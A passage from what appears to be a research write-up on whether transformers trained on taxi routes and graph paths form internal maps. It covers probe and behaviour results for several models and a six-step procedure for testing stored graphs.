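Vafa and colleagues' measures still assess behaviour correctly. They define recovering a map as allowing exactly the routes that the real streets allow, and the random-walk model fails by that definition. Someone who wants directions around a closed street needs a model that works on unusual routes, whatever its hidden states contain. The training sets also ranked in broadly the same order on these measures as on the internal tests.

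| Model | Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy | Next intersection, by probe | Rides that stay on the map | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Altered shortest paths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large model | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small model | 99.7% | 81.9% | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, small model, next-latent training | 99.9% | 94.8% | 97.3% | 78.5% |

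The original verdict looks largely correct for the two shortest-path models, but the low figures in the first column partly reflect the method. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path model, a trained probe identified 92.3% of positions, while matching to the nearest average identified 53.9%. Probes for the next intersection did badly on both models, but probes for the current intersection also struggled at intersections left out of their training, so the position may have been hard to read there.

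The small models lost track of the taxi on 0.56% and 0.24% of steps, compared with 1.52% for the large one, but their maps were not clearly better. They also trained on the data six times instead of once, so their size may not explain the lower error rates. The last model comes from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, which adds a second training goal, predicting the next hidden state from the current one and the next token. Ordinary training does little to make a transformer summarise its position, since attention can always access earlier tokens. The second goal encourages such a summary, and it raised the street probe's accuracy by 13 points compared with the same architecture under ordinary training.

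### A procedure for stored graphs

These studies suggest testing a stored graph in the following order.

1. **Hold out relations, not edges.** Train on every edge, because nothing in the rest of an arbitrary graph determines a missing one. Hold out questions that require several edges, such as the first step towards certain leaves. Keep the test paths separate from the training paths where possible, so that the model can't succeed by joining familiar pieces.
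2. **Train a comparison model with frozen random vectors.** If it does equally well, the task doesn't require organised node vectors. If it fails while the ordinary model succeeds, look for a map, bearing in mind that a deeper layer could hold one.
3. **Compare vector distances with graph distances.** Leave out adjacent pairs, since a local embedding gets those right. Check whether nodes two steps apart are closer than nodes three or four steps apart, and repeat the comparison after shuffling which vector belongs to which node.
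4. **If the distances don't match, train a probe.** Zigzags can hide a map, and so can other kinds of organisation. The Manhattan features cluster by legal moves much more than by location, yet a linear probe predicted the coordinates of held-out intersections almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.988. An untrained model reached about 0.5, so this baseline is worth running too.
5. **Intervene.** Choose an edit for which the map predicts a specific new answer. In a path-star graph, the tester could replace a leaf's vector with the average vector of the inner nodes on another arm. If the model compares vectors to find the arm, it should now output that arm's first node. Random vectors of the same length and vectors from unrelated arms serve as controls.
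6. **Test behaviour on long and unusual routes.** Report these separately from ordinary ones. If they fail, check whether the model has lost its position before concluding that its map is wrong.

Relabelling can still help if the tester is able to train a second model. The second model starts from the same initial weights and trains on the same graph with its labels shuffled. If the organisation comes from the graph, nodes at the same positions in the graph should end up with similar relations to each other in both models, even though their labels differ. If the organisation follows the labels instead, it probably comes from the starting vectors or, in a pretrained model, from what the words already meant.
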